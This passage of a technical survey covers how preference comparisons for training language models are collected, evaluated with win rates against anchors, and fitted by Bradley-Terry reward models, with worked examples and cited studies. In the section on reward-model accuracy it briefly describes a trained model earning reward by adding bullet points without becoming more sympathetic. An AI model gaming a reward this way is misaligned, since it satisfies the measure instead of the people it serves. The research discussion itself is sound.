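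Developers can also use the ranges as a warning. In the simpler version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when they trained only on harmlessness labels, but 53% when they trained on both. A developer who sees a drop like this can look for the missing variable.

### Disagreement, noise and ties

Suppose 1,000 anonymous annotators each compare A with B once, and 60% choose A. At least three populations could produce this result:

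- Everyone is unsure, and chooses A 60% of the time.
- 60% of people would always choose A, and 40% would always choose B.
- 20% of people would always choose A. The other 80% think the responses are equally good, but the form has no option for a tie, so they toss a coin.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that labels like these determine A's overall share of wins but can't distinguish between the three cases. Each case calls for a different approach. If annotators are unsure, the developer can average out the noise. If they have firm and opposite opinions, the developer might train a model for each camp. If they see a tie, the developer shouldn't train the model to prefer either response.

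Having the same annotators judge the pair twice helps distinguish the three cases. Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time in all three, but an annotator who judges twice gives different answers 48% of the time if everyone is unsure, 40% if most people choose at random, and never if opinions are firm. The difference between the two disagreement rates is twice the variance of the annotators' individual preference probabilities.

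In the equal mix of groups 1 and 2, for example, different annotators disagree 49.5% of the time. Members of group 1 contradict themselves 18% of the time and members of group 2 do so 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. The other 24.5 points of disagreement between annotators come from lasting differences of opinion. Repeated labels still can't distinguish someone who is unsure from someone who sees a tie, so the collector also needs to let annotators abstain.

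All this assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes a guess look like a firm opinion. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labels, so they didn't have to account for annotators' memory. They intend collectors to gather repeats for a small subset of the data, which would at least make it feasible to collect the two judgments several weeks apart.

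### Recovering an average score

Anonymous labels have a related problem even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes several types of people, each scoring responses differently, and aims for the response with the highest average score.

In the two-group example, a 90% preference for A means that group 1 scores A higher by 2.20, while a 20% preference for A means that group 2 scores B higher by 1.39. If group 1 makes up 40% of annotators, B wins 52% of comparisons, but A's average score is higher by 0.05. The two rankings differ because the logistic function flattens out, so when a preference is already strong, a large increase in the score difference raises the chance of winning only a little. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous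 labels, and that this holds for any continuous preference model, not just Bradley-Terry.

Each annotator type's Bradley-Terry scores include an undetermined constant, which can change which group looks worse off. A rule such as "maximise the lowest group's score" therefore has no definite answer, which is the reason for using the average instead. But Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, so the average can give a lot of weight to a consistent preference about something trivial.

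 Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, and someone can be very consistent about something trivial.

A collector that records each annotator's group can estimate the groups' scores separately and average them. If it knows only which labels came from the same person, two labels per person are enough to estimate how much scores vary between people. Shirali's team uses this estimate to correct DPO approximately.

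If every pair has a label from every type of annotator, training only on the pairs where all types agree makes it possible to recover the average score difference exactly. In the example, both groups choose A 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time and both choose B 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time. Among these agreements, the odds in favour of A are 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, the sum of the two groups' score differences (2.20 and −1.39), and halving it gives the average for an equal mix. This method discards the other 74% of the data. Shirali's team proves that with more than three types, any consistent loss function of this direct kind has to discard the disagreements.

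They tried this with Llama 3 8B and three types of simulated user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The DPO-trained model agreed with the true average score on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4%. But the simulated users relabelled each pair until all three types agreed, so the better result needed many more labels.

### Offering three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that annotators' choices among three responses can reveal more about a mixed population than their choices between two. Suppose half of all people want long answers and half want short ones, equally strongly. Every pair then splits 50:50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. If annotators instead choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, each answer gets a third of the choices when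 nobody cares about length, but the medium one gets only about 5% when people are divided, assuming a logit model in which each step in length changes a person's score by 3.

The general result is that one choice among three responses per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. It holds when scores are a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough in those features, and the responses people are shown are unrelated to their preferences. Many varied binary choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

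In a simulation with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, each user made a single choice. The researchers sorted users into types and trained a model for each type. For the opposed personalities, the best model picked the preferred response 51.5% and 55.0% of the time when users chose between two responses, and 58.4% of the time for both when they chose among three. Models trained using the users' true personalities reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so recording who the annotators were improved accuracy far more than offering a third response.

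### Testing whether two groups differ

Before training separate models or reweighting, a collector may want to know whether two groups of annotators have different preferences. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tests the hypothesis that both groups have the same preference probability for every pair, against the alternative that the typical difference exceeds some threshold.

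Without further assumptions, measuring disagreement between groups requires at least two labels per pair from each group. Let X₁ and X₂ be two labels from group 1, equal to 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the same for group 2. On average, the product (X₁ − Y₁)(X₂ − Y₂) equals the squared difference between the groups' preference probabilities, which is zero if the groups agree and 0.49 for groups 1 and 2. With one label from each group, we can see only whether the labels match. They match half the time if everyone is guessing, but also if both groups have firm opinions that conflict on half the pairs.

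Evidence adds up across pairs, so a test can detect a general difference without identifying which pairs cause it. In real data, the test should also treat each annotator as a unit, because labels from the same person are not independent.

Rastogi and colleagues used a version of the test for rankings and found that sushi preferences differed significantly by age, gender and region. They also found that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from their numerical ratings, so two datasets can disagree because their questions took different forms, even if the annotators are similar.

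### Datasets that record who judged

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was an early attempt to link judgments to detailed profiles of the people who made them. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They included census-matched samples from the UK and the US. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

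The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. Some may also come from people in different places asking about different things, although Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation.

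They also simulated letting a sample of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. Compared with a model chosen by a representative sample, one chosen by 100 white Americans tended to get higher ratings from the population as a whole but lower ratings from people who weren't white. No model was the favourite of most Americans, and the most popular was chosen 45% of the time when it was among the options.

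*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. Its annotators live in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they choose among four responses in each judgment. The table compares it with the two older datasets.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
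| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The shared prompts let researchers compare groups on the same responses, which PRISM's design mostly doesn't allow. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

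### Responses that let annotators disagree

A diverse pool of annotators is of little use if the responses they compare are all alike. If every response to a question about grief is secular, religious annotators cannot show that they would have preferred a religious one.

To measure how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries, using responses written to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from an emphasis on security (which they call survival values) to an emphasis on self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

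Drawing more responses is an inefficient way to fix this. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent draws have only a 15% chance of including at least one, and reaching 60% takes 23 draws. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either, because it varies the wording more than the values.

The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear. Zhang's team did this by prompting one model to write four responses representing diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

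They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied responses. They built three datasets from the PRISM prompts, with responses drawn independently from one model, independently from 21 models, or with negative correlation from one model. A GPT-4o judge labelled each pair according to a chosen value, such as traditional over secular. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn responses beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated responses won about 70–90% of the time.

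The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so these figures show that the models learned the judge's idea of each value, which may differ from people's. The prompt also specifies diverse values. A collector who wants to learn whether people disagree about length or tone would probably need to ask for variety in those instead.

### Language models as judges

Replacing people with a language model as the judge changes the preference classifier, just as recruiting a different group of people would. The label then depends on the model's training and instructions. Running the same model 100 times reduces random errors, but is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people.

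Zhang's team checked their GPT-4o judge against hand-made labels. Given two responses written for the survey, the judge picked the one that better expressed a given value 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, it was right 85.8% of the time for traditional versus secular values and 78.3% for survival versus self-expression. These fairly high scores measure how well the judge recognises a value in a text, which is easier to check than how well it predicts which response people will prefer.

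When people disagree, agreement with individual labels is also a poor test of a judge. In the running example, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so two random annotators agree 52% of the time. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time, so it scores higher than a human annotator even though its labels don't reflect the 40% who prefer B. A better test is to compare the share of the judge's votes that each response receives with its share of people's votes, using prompts that many people have judged, such as the 2,582 in Community Alignment.

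## Evaluation metrics that the comparisons support

A developer has to turn thousands of judgments, whether from people or language models, into one score per model. The score could be the share of comparisons the evaluated model wins, the average score a reward model gives its responses, how often the evaluated model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones, or its loss on held-out pairs. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that, given two conditions, only some form of win rate can be justified from the comparisons alone.

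### Two conditions and a proof

We write φ(π; p, ν) to denote a metric's score for model π on prompts from the distribution p against the anchor ν. We hold the annotators' preference probabilities fixed throughout.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt x, a model that always gives response y, and an anchor that always gives response y₀. The score must then rise with the chance that annotators prefer y:

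φ = h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x)), where h is a strictly increasing function

Without this condition, a model could get a high score for always giving the response that people like less.

Prevalence-consistency covers mixtures. If a model answers like π₁ with probability a and like π₂ with probability b = 1 − a, its score must be the same mixture of their scores:

φ(aπ₁ + bπ₂; p, ν) = a φ(π₁; p, ν) + b φ(π₂; p, ν)

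The same rule applies to mixing two sets of prompts or two anchors. For example, if a model scores 0.7 on coding and 0.5 on poetry, and a quarter of the prompts are about coding and the rest about poetry, its overall score must be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The proof breaks a complicated case into simple ones. Suppose there are two prompts, and on each prompt the model has two possible responses and so does the anchor. Prevalence-consistency splits φ into a weighted sum of two scores, one for each prompt. Splitting the model's responses gives four scores, and splitting the anchor's gives eight. Each of the eight involves one prompt, one response and one opponent, so preference-consistency fixes its value as h of a preference probability. Its weight is the product of three shares: the prompt's, the response's and the opponent's. The same argument works for any number of prompts and responses,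 which leaves only

φ(π; p, ν) = E_{x∼p} E_{y∼π} E_{y₀∼ν} [h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))]

Any score of this form also meets both conditions, because an average is linear in the shares. Zhang and Ranganath call such a score an h-win rate. When h leaves the probability unchanged, the h-win rate is the ordinary win rate.

In the running example, suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, and the anchor does the same with B and C. The four pairings are equally likely, so the ordinary win rate is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.95)/4 = 0.6625. The function h must act on each of the four probabilities before they are averaged. Taking the logarithm of the model's win rate on each prompt and averaging over prompts would break prevalence-consistency.

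### How the anchor changes the winner

Under these conditions, the developer can choose the anchor, and which model wins can depend on that choice. The table shows win rates against two anchors for three models, each of which always gives its own fixed response.

| | Equal mix of A, B and C | 45% A, 45% B, 10% C |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| Always B | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Always C | 0.317 | 0.253 |

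B wins against the equal mix because it beats C so often. If the anchor gives C with probability c, A's lead over B is

0.10 × (1 − c) − 0.35 × c = 0.10 − 0.45c

This is positive when c is below 2/9 (about 22%) and negative when c is above it, regardless of how the anchor divides the rest between A and B. Adding a weak model to the pool of opponents could therefore change the winner, even though the annotators and the two leading models stay the same.

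The choice of h can also change the ranking. A common alternative is the logit, log[t/(1 − t)], which stretches differences near 0 and 1. It gives B more credit for beating C 95% of the time, so B scores higher than A once C's share of the anchor passes 14%. Against an anchor of 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, A has the higher ordinary win rate (0.56 to 0.55), but B has the higher logit win rate (0.43 to 0.24). The two conditions don't determine which win rate is right.

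The anchor matters less when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that always giving the highest-scoring response is then optimal for every anchor and every h, because that response has the best chance against every opponent. But the anchor can still change the ranking of models that fall short of this optimum. Suppose a steady model always gives a response with a score of 0, while an erratic one gives responses with scores of 3 and −3 equally often. Against an anchor with a score of 3, the steady model wins 5% of comparisons and the erratic one 25%. Against an anchor with a score of −3, the steady model wins 95% and the erratic one 75%.

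A win rate is therefore incomplete without its anchor, prompts and judges. Many automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, compare every model with a single anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor affects the ranking. They had five language-model judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard 2.0 benchmark. For each judge, they then checked how closely the ranking from a single anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

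With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with about 2% of model pairs ordered differently. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 9%. The rankings agreed much less with human votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Even with the best anchor for this purpose, Qwen3 32B, 21% of pairs were in a different order from the human ranking, and with o3 the figure was 34%. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

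A very strong anchor wastes comparisons. The judge preferred o3 to all the other models on about 500 of the benchmark's 750 prompts, and those prompts provide no information about how the other models differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 55:45 advantage between two models would take more prompts than the benchmark contains, about 1,370 with o3 as the anchor and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor they tested.

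More prompts would fix this loss of precision, but they wouldn't remove a real dependence on the anchor. Such dependence is likely when preferences are non-transitive, meaning one model beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first doesn't beat the third. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were least transitive when all three models performed similarly, which is also when their order is most uncertain. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments didn't follow this pattern.

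### Ranking accuracy, average reward and loss

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which a model scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one. For a language model, the score can be the probability of writing the response. Ranking accuracy breaks prevalence-consistency because it weights each pair by how often the pair appears in the test data, even if the model would almost never write either response.

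Suppose the held-out pairs all compare A with B, and A is preferred in 60% of them. A model that writes C 90% of the time, A 6% and B 4% ranks A above B, so it agrees with 60% of the labels, the most any model can. A model that writes B 51% of the time and A 49% ranks B above A, so it agrees with only 40%. But against an equal mix of A, B and C, the first model has a win rate of 34% and the second has 59%.

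Average reward comes closer to meeting the conditions. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of a preference probability is the difference between two scores:

logit P(y ≻ y₀ | x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)

Averaging both sides over the prompts, the model's responses and the anchor's responses gives

logit win rate = E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y₀)]

The last term depends only on the prompts and the anchor, so it is the same for every model tested. Average reward is therefore the logit win rate plus a constant. The undetermined constant in each prompt's scores cancels if the models answer the same prompts.

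This equivalence fails when annotators' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the running example, any fixed set of scores puts A and B in a single order, or ties them, but the correct order depends on how often the anchor gives C. Average reward also requires the true scores, but developers only have a reward model's estimates, and training can raise those without improving the responses.

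Loss on held-out pairs is also an unreliable metric. A model can lower its DPO loss by ranking the logged responses better while moving most of its probability to bad responses outside the log. Zhang and Ranganath show that the problem remains even if the developer collects new comparisons between the trained model and the starting model.

In an example adapted from theirs, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer response X to Y 90% of the time and Y to Z 60% of the time. The table uses β = 1 and compares two trained models with the starting model, which is also the anchor.

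| | Writes X | Writes Y | Writes Z | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Cautious model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 51% |
| Bold model | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.86 | 78% |

The bold model has by far the best win rate and the worst loss. DPO predicts which response annotators prefer from how much training changed each response's probability. Because the bold model has almost stopped writing Y, DPO predicts with near certainty that Z is better than Y, even though annotators prefer Y 60% of the time. The loss penalises this mistake heavily. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

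### Does reward-model accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

The accuracy of a reward model could be useful for predicting the quality of a language model trained with it, although it doesn't measure any language model's quality. Testing a reward model on a benchmark takes much less compute than training a language model with it.

A reward model's benchmark score best predicts its usefulness when the model only has to choose between finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct response from four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the chosen responses' average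 result on seven other evaluations.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik's team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but suitable ones with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar performance. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

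Even for best-of-N sampling, how well scores predict results depends on the benchmark. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites correlations ranging from −0.4 to 0.4 for benchmarks such as the original RewardBench. Correlations are also low when predicting what individual users want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and lower correlations for two alternative benchmarks.

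Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the models trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, both of which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when either was used to train Qwen3-8B. But on other evaluations, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

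Lai's team thinks RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning didn't match a reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained with such a reward model could then earn rewards by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained model's performance (0.22 to 0.38), while a stricter score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation above 0.92.

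Those figures come from a handful of reward models, including the team's own, and another language model wrote the reference explanations. The reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%. Correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range, which may explain part of the contrast with Malik's experiment on 113 reward models.

Some mistakes by a reward model can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In a simplified version, training pushes up a response at a rate of

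π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where V is the average reward of the model's current responses. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 but the model writes it only 1% of the time, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and the model writes it 30% of the time, and everything else has a reward of −1. Then V is −0.44, and the push towards the mediocre response is about 26 times stronger. Training can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would be less accurate but would remove the trap.

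Shang's team used 13 reward models to train four language models, with a separate reward model standing in for people's true preferences. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when the team ignored errors in which every rejected response scored below the language model's average. They also tried giving more weight to test examples with responses the language model was likely to write, which is closer to what prevalence-consistency requires, but this didn't consistently help.

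### Estimating a win rate from old comparisons

Directly measuring a new model's win rate requires new judgments. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, points out that collecting them can be prohibitive during development, partly because it slows experiments. Developers can sometimes reuse old judgments through importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons involving responses that the new model writes often.

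Suppose each old comparison has a response y drawn from μ and an opponent drawn from the anchor. The developer multiplies the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, by

w(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

and averages over all comparisons. Response y appears in the log with probability μ(y | x), so multiplying by w(y) replaces that probability with π(y | x). On average, the estimate equals the new model's win rate.

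For example, suppose the log contains A, B and C equally often, both as responses and as opponents, and a new model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Dividing each probability by 1/3 gives weights of 0.6, 2.1 and 0.3. The estimated win rate is

(0.6 × 0.567 + 2.1 × 0.617 + 0.3 × 0.317) / 3 = 0.577

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, as they do when reweighting annotators. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight, which here is (0.36 + 4.41 + 0.09)/3 = 1.62. So 1,000 old comparisons give about the same precision as 617 new ones.

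The developer can change the anchor in the same way by weighting the opponents. Switching to the mix of 45% A, 45% B and 10% C lowers the model's win rate to 0.486, and the 1,000 comparisons then have an effective sample size of about 496.

Importance weighting fails when the new model writes responses that aren't in the log. Suppose the log contains only B and C, equally often. Against an equal mix of those two, the new model's B and C responses contribute 0.7 × 0.725 + 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.535 to its win rate. The other 20% of its responses are A, which nobody compared, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.2. The win rate could be anywhere from 53.5% to 73.5%, no matter how many comparisons the log contains.

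Long responses make existing comparisons less useful, even if both models could produce every response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small differences between the models compound as responses get longer. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% per token, and the differences are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, 1,000 existing comparisons would be worth about 600 new ones for 50-token responses, but only about seven for 500-token responses.

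The developer also needs to know μ. Companies may not disclose their models' token probabilities, and nobody can calculate the chance that a person would have written a particular Reddit reply. If the collector picked the best and worst of many samples, μ must also account for that selection.

Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. In their accuracy test, Shang's team averaged log probabilities over tokens so that long responses didn't get tiny weights. This is a reasonable way to give likely responses more influence, but the resulting weights no longer give an unbiased estimate of the win rate. For most new models that write long responses, collecting new comparisons is probably better.

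### What averaging leaves out

The main objection to Zhang and Ranganath's uniqueness claim is that prevalence-consistency already assumes that results should be averaged in proportion to frequency. That assumption is a value choice, and it rules out several measures that developers might reasonably want.

Worst-case performance is one metric that breaks prevalence-consistency. Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons on both cooking and medical questions, while a rival wins 90% on cooking and 40% on medicine. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the rival has the higher overall win rate, at 65%. A hospital might still prefer the first model because its worst score is higher. But the rival's minimum over both kinds of question is 40%, while prevalence-consistency requires the average of its separate scores, which is 65%.

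Fairness between groups of annotators conflicts with preference-consistency instead. In the earlier example, two equally large groups disagree about A and B. Against an anchor that always answers B, a model that always answers A wins 55% of comparisons overall, but only 20% in the group that prefers B. A model that always answers B would win 50% in both groups. A metric that uses only the pooled 55% can't reflect the difference between the groups.

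These metrics also don't measure diversity. If people like two poems equally, a model that always recites one of them gets the same score as a model that alternates. Someone who asks for a poem every day would probably prefer the one that alternates.

Zhang and Ranganath reply that any other idea of quality needs assumptions from outside the comparisons. This is true of the hospital, but the comparisons don't show that each question matters in proportion to its frequency any more than they show that medical questions matter more than cooking questions. The best argument for averaging is that it uses only the weights the developer has already chosen for the prompts and the anchor.

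Developers can still build a worst-case or group measure from win rates. They can calculate a win rate for each type of prompt or group of annotators, provided they recorded the groups, and then combine the results by a rule they can justify. Measuring diversity requires different data, because an annotator who sees only one response from each model can't show whether they value variety. Collectors would have to ask people to compare sets of responses.

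## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

A reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of the opponent. It therefore ranks A and B from the running example in one order, even though either can have the higher win rate, depending on the anchor. The sampling design determines that order. To separate this effect from that of having too few labels, suppose that the collector has unlimited labels and the reward model can give any response any score.

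### Sampling as a set of weights

Suppose annotators prefer i to j with probability p, while the reward model's scores imply a probability q = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Part of this loss comes from annotators' own disagreement and would remain even if q equalled p. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities,

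D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

which is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. Pairs that come up more often contribute more to the total. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the loss over the whole dataset is proportional to

Σ cᵢⱼ D(P(i ≻ j) ‖ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where cᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that are between i and j. These shares are the comparison distribution, and the choice of pairs affects the fitted scores only through them.

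If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, their true scores make every divergence zero, so the sum is zero whatever the weights. The collector could compare one pair ten times as often as another, and the reward model would still learn the right probability for both. This holds only for pairs that appear in the data.

If annotators don't follow the model, the fitted scores depend on the weights. In the running example, no scores can make all three divergences zero, so the fit is a compromise. The table shows the best fit when the collector draws both responses independently from an equal mix of A, B and C, and from a mix of 45% A, 45% B and 10% C.

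| | Annotators | Fit with equal mix | Fit with 45/45/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A preferred to C | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| B preferred to C | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A's score minus B's | – | −0.22 | +0.23 |

With the equal mix, each pair gets a third of the comparisons and the fit is off by 16 percentage points on every pair. With the other mix, 69% of comparisons are between A and B, and the fit is within about 4 points on that pair but off by 19 on the other two. The highest-scoring response changes from B to A, even though the annotators' preferences are the same under both mixes.

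Reinforcement learning can magnify these small gaps. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, B's lead of 0.22 causes training to multiply B's probability relative to A's by about 9. Under the other mix, training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 10.

A developer can also reweight the comparisons after collecting them. To turn the equal mix into the 45/45/10 mix, they count each A–B comparison 2.08 times and each of the others 0.46 times. As with win rates, this works only if the data includes every pair that matters.

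Missing pairs can do more damage than unequal weights. Suppose the collector compares A with C and B with C, but never A with B. The reward model can then fit both observed probabilities exactly by scoring A 0.41 above C and B 2.94 above C. With those scores, it predicts that B beats A 93% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. This error doesn't show up in the training loss, which is already at its minimum.

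A Bradley-Terry model can exactly fit any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 if the comparisons contain no loops like the one formed by A–B, B–C and A–C. A good fit to loop-free comparisons is therefore no evidence that annotators follow the model.

### A theorem on sampling dependence

The change of winner in the running example is a case of a general result. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gets any preference probability wrong, some other sampling distribution over the same responses would produce different scores.

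Their proof changes how often the collector draws one response. Suppose we start from the equal mix, where the fitted model gives A a 76% chance of beating C, when the true rate is 60%. We then halve the shares of A and B, so that C makes up two-thirds of the draws. Under the old scores, A would win 66% of the time against a random draw, but it actually wins 58%. The best scores always match the actual average, as the next part shows, so the reward model has to change.

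Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't reduce each response to a score, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns P(i ≻ j) for every pair in the data, however often each pair appears. With limited data, it will still be more accurate on common pairs than on rare ones.

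### More data, same compromise

Pukdee and colleagues tested what happens to a misspecified reward model as the amount of data grows. They made 16 artificial items and used a small neural network to assign a true score to each combination of prompt and response. One set of simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model with these scores. The other set did not follow the model, but was designed so that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model still had the same scores. They then trained networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons.

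| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, Bradley-Terry preferences | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Error in scores, other preferences | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| Error in pair probabilities, Bradley-Terry preferences | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in pair probabilities, other preferences | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The scores converged about equally well in both cases, but the predicted probabilities stayed much less accurate when preferences didn't fit the model. Their error was still falling slowly at the largest sample size, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where it would level off. But the gap between the two cases was no smaller with the largest dataset (3.9 points) than with the smallest (3.3 points).

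A misspecified reward model would also give the same scores when retrained on more data, so stable scores don't show that a model is right. A better check is to collect many labels for a few pairs and compare the share of votes each response gets with the predicted probability. The pairs should include some loops, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A, because the model can fit pairs outside loops whatever people prefer.

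### Ranking by average wins

When the collector draws both responses independently from μ, it is possible to say exactly which compromise the reward model reaches. The loss to minimise is

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢ μⱼ P(i ≻ j) log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The score rᵢ appears both where i wins and where it loses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and collecting all the terms gives

∂L/∂rᵢ = μᵢ Σⱼ μⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − P(i ≻ j)]

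At the minimum this must be zero for every response, so

Σⱼ μⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ μⱼ P(i ≻ j)

The right-hand side is the average-win score, the chance that response i beats a random draw from μ, counting a draw of i itself as a tie. The left-hand side is the same average computed from the reward model's predictions. The reward model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors for each response have to cancel in the average. With the equal mix, for example, it understates A's chance against B by 16 points and overstates A's chance against C by the same amount, so A's average is still correct, at 0.567.

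The ranking follows in one more step. Define

f(t) = Σⱼ μⱼ σ(t − rⱼ)

f(t) is the average-win score that the reward model would predict for a response with score t. Because f(t) always rises with t and response i's true average-win score is f(rᵢ), a response with a higher average-win score must also have a higher reward-model score. The best-scoring response changed because B has a higher average-win score than A with the equal mix but a lower one with the 45/45/10 mix.

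The average-win scores equal the win rates of A and B against these two mixes as anchors. A collector who chooses μ is in effect choosing the reward model's anchor. Many collectors choose μ by using whichever models are available, and may not realise that this also determines the anchor.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it, as did Ford. All four assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the equation describes the true scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the ranking result to RLHF for pairs drawn uniformly at random.

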